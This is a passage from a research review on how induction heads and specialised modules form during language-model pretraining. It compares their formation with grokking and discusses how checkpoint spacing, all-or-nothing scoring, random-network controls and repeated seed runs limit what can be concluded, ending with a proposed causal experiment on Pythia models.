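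The surge probably doesn't mark the formation of induction heads. For this batch size and context length, the law predicts that they emerge at about 0.4 billion tokens. In reply to reviewers, Lv and colleagues report that the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used had already levelled off at about 1.85 billion tokens. They take this as evidence that the model had finished learning to copy within ordinary text, and that the later surge is generalisation to random text.

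On this reading, the delay is real, since reliable copying of random tokens takes about eight times as much training as in-context learning takes to level off. But the test is very unlike the training text, because the model must pick one sequence out of 50 with no help from meaning or grammar. In standard grokking experiments, the held-out examples come from the same task as the training examples. Here, the same heads could simply be getting more accurate until they can handle a harder case.

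The scoring may also exaggerate the suddenness of the surge, because an answer counts as correct only if all six tokens are right. Reporting the accuracy for each token would show how much of the suddenness comes from the scoring.

### Grokking, induction heads and modules compared

None of the three studies identifies a memorising circuit that holds back a better one. In the usual grokking experiments, the delay depends on such competition. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats it as a race between memorising and generalising, and finds that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus increases. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no tested model size showed a delay in all ten random seeds. In pretraining, the constant supply of new text should make memorising an even poorer strategy.

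The table compares what researchers have found about grokking with the evidence on induction heads and modules.

| | Grokking in small networks | Induction-head formation | Module formation in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated data | Needed for the gap between training and test performance | Not needed, though patterns must repeat within a text | Not needed: OLMoE's neurons already differ by kind of text after 0.4% of pretraining |
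| Gap between fitting and generalising | Yes, by definition | None with new sequences at every step; present when a small set is reused | No evidence |
| Competing memorising circuit | Yes in modular addition, though some simpler models grok without one | No evidence of one when training on new text | No evidence |
| Role of weight decay | Strong, and often speeds up generalisation, but not always necessary | Raised final copying accuracy in one study; no evidence that it is necessary | No evidence from pretraining; an L1 penalty worked better than an L2 penalty in small arithmetic networks |
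| Hidden gradual progress | Yes, for thousands of epochs in modular addition | Some in simplified or clamped networks; limited evidence from ordinary training | No evidence |
| Sharpness | Late jump in test accuracy; some evidence that the boundary between outcomes sharpens with the modulus | Fast change early in training; no finite-size test | Large early rise in one pair of tasks, but no clear evidence of a general jump |

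Induction-head formation has the most in common with grokking. Both learning curves show a sudden improvement, and the mechanisms are probably somewhat similar too. An induction head has several parts that are of little use alone, which helps to explain its slow start. The addition circuit needs its input, middle and output layers to use the same waves, so its parts probably depend on one another in a similar way. The grokking experiments did not test this dependence by clamping.

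In the later stage of grokking, weight decay removes memorised answers that had been hiding the new circuit's effect. This stage has no known counterpart when induction heads form on new text. But Nanda and colleagues did see grokking when the same kind of network reused a small set of sequences, so grokking might still occur during pretraining on a small collection of text that developers repeat many times. The three studies in this section did not examine such text separately.

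For modules, any resemblance to grokking is only in the shape of the curves, and even that depends mainly on the jumps that Li and Li measured between two very similar grammar tasks. The delays in OLMoE's benchmark scores, in grammar and in copying also resemble grokking only in curve shape, because one score improves later than another but the researchers have not shown that a memorising circuit causes the delay.

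## What checkpoint studies can and cannot show about origins

Biderman's *Pythia* checkpoints make it easy to study when something appears in a model. In the later paper *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also ask why a model developed a behaviour, because studying only the finished model can be misleading. Their example is neurons that respond to only one class of output. These neurons seemed to be a promising way to understand networks until one study found that they harm performance and another found that they are left over from early training. The modules in a finished language model could likewise be either useful or left over from an earlier stage.

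Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to date a change to the gap between two checkpoints, put changes in order if they fall in different gaps, and rule out causes that come too late. OLMoE's neurons already differ by kind of text at 20 billion tokens, so nothing later in training can explain why they first separated.

The order of events doesn't establish a cause. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of small Pythia models with different random seeds. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models begin to learn gender agreement and also shift suddenly towards predicting male words. Either change could contribute to the other, or both could follow from learning which words are common. Even if more closely spaced checkpoints showed that one change came first, a shared cause might have affected it sooner.

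### One smooth rise, sampled and drawn in different ways

Suppose a score rises smoothly from 0 to 100% over 3 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run. The score is $3x^2 - 2x^3$, where $x$ is the fraction of those 3 billion tokens completed, so it rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. If the rise begins at 1 billion tokens, checkpoints every 0.5 billion record 0, 7, 26, 50, 74, 93 and 100% during the rise. Checkpoints every 10 billion record 0% at the start of training and 100% at 10 billion, with no intermediate scores.

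The table shows how much of a graph's width this rise and an identical one beginning at 101 billion tokens each take up. The logarithmic axis runs from 0.1 to 300 billion tokens.

| Rise (billion tokens) | Checkpoint spacing (billion tokens) | Checkpoints partway up | Width on a linear axis | Width on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 0 | 3% | No climb visible, as the first point is already at 100% |
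| 101 to 104 | 0.5 | 5 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 101 to 104 | 10 | 0 | 3% | 1% |

On a linear axis, the rise looks like a jump whether the checkpoints are close together or far apart. On a logarithmic axis, the early rise looks gradual if the checkpoints are close together, while the late rise looks almost vertical.

Closely spaced checkpoints can show that a rise was gradual. In the early series, the rise had begun by 1.5 billion tokens and was not complete at 3.5 billion, so it took at least 2 billion. The wide series is consistent with any duration from a single step to 10 billion tokens. The duration of the jump in OLMo 1B's attention sinks is similarly uncertain, because the jump falls between measurements 147 billion tokens apart.

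Conversely, if a score jumps in one step, a line drawn between two distant checkpoints will make the change look gradual.

### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

All-or-nothing scoring, as noted earlier, can also make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models got larger. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, then

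$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

In the earlier five-token example, accuracy rose from 3% to 59% as $p$ went from 0.5 to 0.9, while the expected number of wrong tokens fell linearly from 2.5 to 0.5.

A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each of five digits right 40% of the time gives a completely correct answer about 1% of the time, so it will usually get none right on a 50-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two scoring methods, both of which mark answers right or wrong with no partial credit.

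Some jumps seem to remain even when performance is scored in a better way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks where this happens, including modular arithmetic and translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total change by a typical change between neighbouring models. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is below the cut-off for a jump, even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the third.

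*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is more relevant here because it uses checkpoints from within training runs. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy and two continuous scores all begin to improve once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. This is good evidence that the improvement starts late. But late in training, the loss can take many billions of tokens to fall slightly, so an improvement that is steep when plotted against loss could still take a long time.

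For induction heads, the bump in the training loss is evidence of a fast change, and this evidence doesn't depend on right-or-wrong scoring. Counts of heads and lists of neurons can more easily exaggerate a change because they use cut-offs. Under Xu's rule, a head whose selectivity rises from 49 to 51 is newly counted as an induction head. A neuron that slips from 980th to 990th place drops off Li and Li's lists of 983 neurons, even if its score has barely changed. If many components are close to a cut-off, a small change throughout the network can look like a large turnover. Researchers can check for this by also plotting the underlying scores.

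A smooth overall loss curve can also hide sudden improvements in particular skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found such improvements only when they calculated the loss separately for different types of example.

### Circuits in networks that cannot do the task

Attribution patching ranks the components of any network, even one that can't do the task, and faithfulness tests may not reveal that the task is beyond the network. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an early checkpoint favours the right answer by an average of only 0.02 logits. A circuit that favours it by 0.016 logits keeps 80% of the model's performance and passes the usual test, even though the model can barely do the task.

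Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the feature.

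In many settings, the descriptions worked about equally well for trained and random networks, particularly in the larger models. The test can give low scores, because the descriptions did little better than chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of its usual token vectors. The researchers explain the similar results for trained and random networks by arguing that text already has a structure that autoencoders can find, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network may preserve or even strengthen that structure.

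In the random networks, however, each feature tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as abstract features would. The study therefore shows that an easily described feature may not be a product of training, but not that the features of trained models are meaningless. Because it tested features rather than circuits, it is only indirect evidence about groups of neurons.

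In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. Crosscoders use a similar method, so studies that use them to follow features through training would benefit from the same check.

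Circuit-finding methods can also fail in this way, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends testing explanations against several kinds of altered network. The following controls for a study of modules are based on those recommendations and on the variants that Heap and colleagues used.

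| Control | What it would mean if the control gave the same result |
|---|---|
| Fresh random weights, from at least 20 seeds | The architecture and the prompts are enough to produce it |
| Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | The overall size of the trained weights matters, but not what they have learned |
| Trained token vectors with all other weights random | The information is already in the vectors for single tokens |
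| A trained model that receives noise in place of token vectors | The method finds the pattern whatever the input |
| A trained model with the right answers shuffled between prompts | The result does not depend on the task |
| A checkpoint from just before the model learns the task | General knowledge of words is enough to produce it |

The minimum is 20 seeds because if the trained network scores higher than all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

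Each control has to go through the whole analysis, with the same prompts, list length and method of selecting results. If researchers highlight the most striking of 91 task pairs in the trained model, they should also take the most striking of the 91 in every random network. Li and Li found an overlap of 0.153 before any training, which shows how large the starting value can be.

A component that appears before the ability could still be a precursor of the later circuit. To test this, researchers could disable the component early, continue training and see whether the circuit forms later than it otherwise would or in a different place.

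### What repeated runs show about chance

*PolyPythias* adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million weights, and every run has the usual 154 checkpoints. In most runs, the models start to improve on the easier benchmarks at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Two of the ten runs of the largest model are exceptions, with spikes in the training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. A researcher with only one of those two runs could easily have mistaken the spikes and drops for a normal stage of training.

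Models with similar curves can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' individual answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stays there. They suspect the early agreement arises because all the models start with the same wrong default answers.

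The consistent timing across runs is evidence that it isn't due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. For instance, the cause could be the batch size or the learning-rate schedule, which are the same in every run. The models' internal representations change at a rate that roughly follows the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000, when the learning rate stops rising. Some apparent stages of development could therefore come from the schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues add that early changes may happen at such similar times in every run that comparing runs can't show what they are connected with. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene during training.

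The runs also can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of data order, because each new seed changed both. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a later analysis of the runs by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025), in which the predictions of different runs first become more alike, then diverge, and in larger models slowly become more alike again. The divergence can't be attributed to the starting weights alone, because according to *PolyPythias* the data order differed too, although Trott describes it as the same. Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that both matter. A 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, cited in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), found that the two contributed equally to variation in performance.

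Zhao and colleagues found that chance can decide which of two solutions a network learns. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. Across 80 random seeds of a six-layer network, most runs learned the English rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the other rule and scored 0%.

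The runs also fell into clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous loss, so right-or-wrong scoring did not cause the clusters. In a separate experiment on adding long numbers, the share of successful runs grew gradually with network size in most cases, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A graph with one run per size could therefore show a sudden jump even though only the odds of success had changed gradually. These experiments vary the network size or the data mix, so they don't show that a jump *within* one training run has the same explanation.

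Researchers could test whether the random seed affects which tasks share neurons by comparing the groupings of tasks across the ten existing PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters. The comparison would probably be informative only about language tasks, since models this small do little better than guessing on many reasoning benchmarks.

### Four questions about a specialised component

Claims about the origin of modules often combine four questions that need different evidence.

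| Question | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When does the function appear? | Close checkpoints, a continuous score and a stated rule for dating | Induction heads in Pythia, at about 2 billion tokens |
| When does the set of components become fixed? | Comparison of the components at each checkpoint with those at the end | A name-mover head in Pythia-160M that loses its role at 30 billion tokens |
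| Does the model need the components? | Removal at each checkpoint, compared with removal of random components | Heads that help to work out a word's meaning in Pythia-14M |
| What caused them to form? | A change to the suspected cause during training | Suppression of grammatical attention in BERT |

The Pythia-14M example comes from Rivière and Trott's study of how models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "She liked the marinated lamb", *marinated* shows that the lamb is food. Around step 1,000, the similarity between the model's representations of such words began to match human judgements. At the same time, two of the four heads in one layer began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

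Timing alone would have made these heads look important, so the researchers tested whether they were by disabling them at every checkpoint and comparing the damage with that from disabling random heads. Disabling the chosen heads did more harm, except early in training, when the model didn't yet have the ability. Trott notes that some of the ability remained even with these heads disabled, especially in larger models, where several heads seem to do similar work.

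Removing a head from a saved model shows quite well whether the model needs that head, but not why it came to be needed. A head may be necessary at step 10,000 because the training data favour what it does, because its random starting weights gave it an advantage, or because another head had already developed a different function. Removing it has the same effect in all three cases, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

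### An experiment that could identify a cause

To find out what causes a structure to form, researchers have to change the suspected cause during training. The clamping experiments did this for induction heads, and the experiments on BERT changed both whether and when grammatical attention could develop. A comparable test for modules would need closely spaced early checkpoints, several random seeds, data orders varied separately from the seeds, and an intervention during training.

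The test of interference suggested earlier could be extended in this way. Researchers could train Pythia-410M from five sets of starting weights, each with five data orders, making 25 combinations. Differences between models with the same data order would come from the starting weights, and differences between models with the same weights from the order. For each combination there would be three runs:

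- one with normal training;
- one that removes the part of each update that harms predictions on other kinds of text;
- one that removes a random part of the same size, to check whether any disturbance has the same effect.

If each run lasted 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens, all 75 runs would use about 315 billion tokens, slightly more than one full Pythia run. The second kind of run would need extra computation to find the harmful part. The researchers could save every step up to step 200 and every tenth step after that, and include the controls for untrained networks.

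Interference would be a likely cause if neurons separated less in the second kind of run than in the other two. Removing part of an update can slow learning, so the researchers should compare models at the same loss as well as at the same number of tokens. They should also repeat the experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, since the learning rate is still rising for much of this period.

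Runs this short could explain how neurons begin to specialise in different kinds of text, but not how a large model comes to have separate neurons for physical and social reasoning. To study that, researchers could resume training from a checkpoint saved just before the reasoning abilities appear, and intervene. They would need the optimiser's saved state as well as the weights, so that the resumed run behaves like the original.
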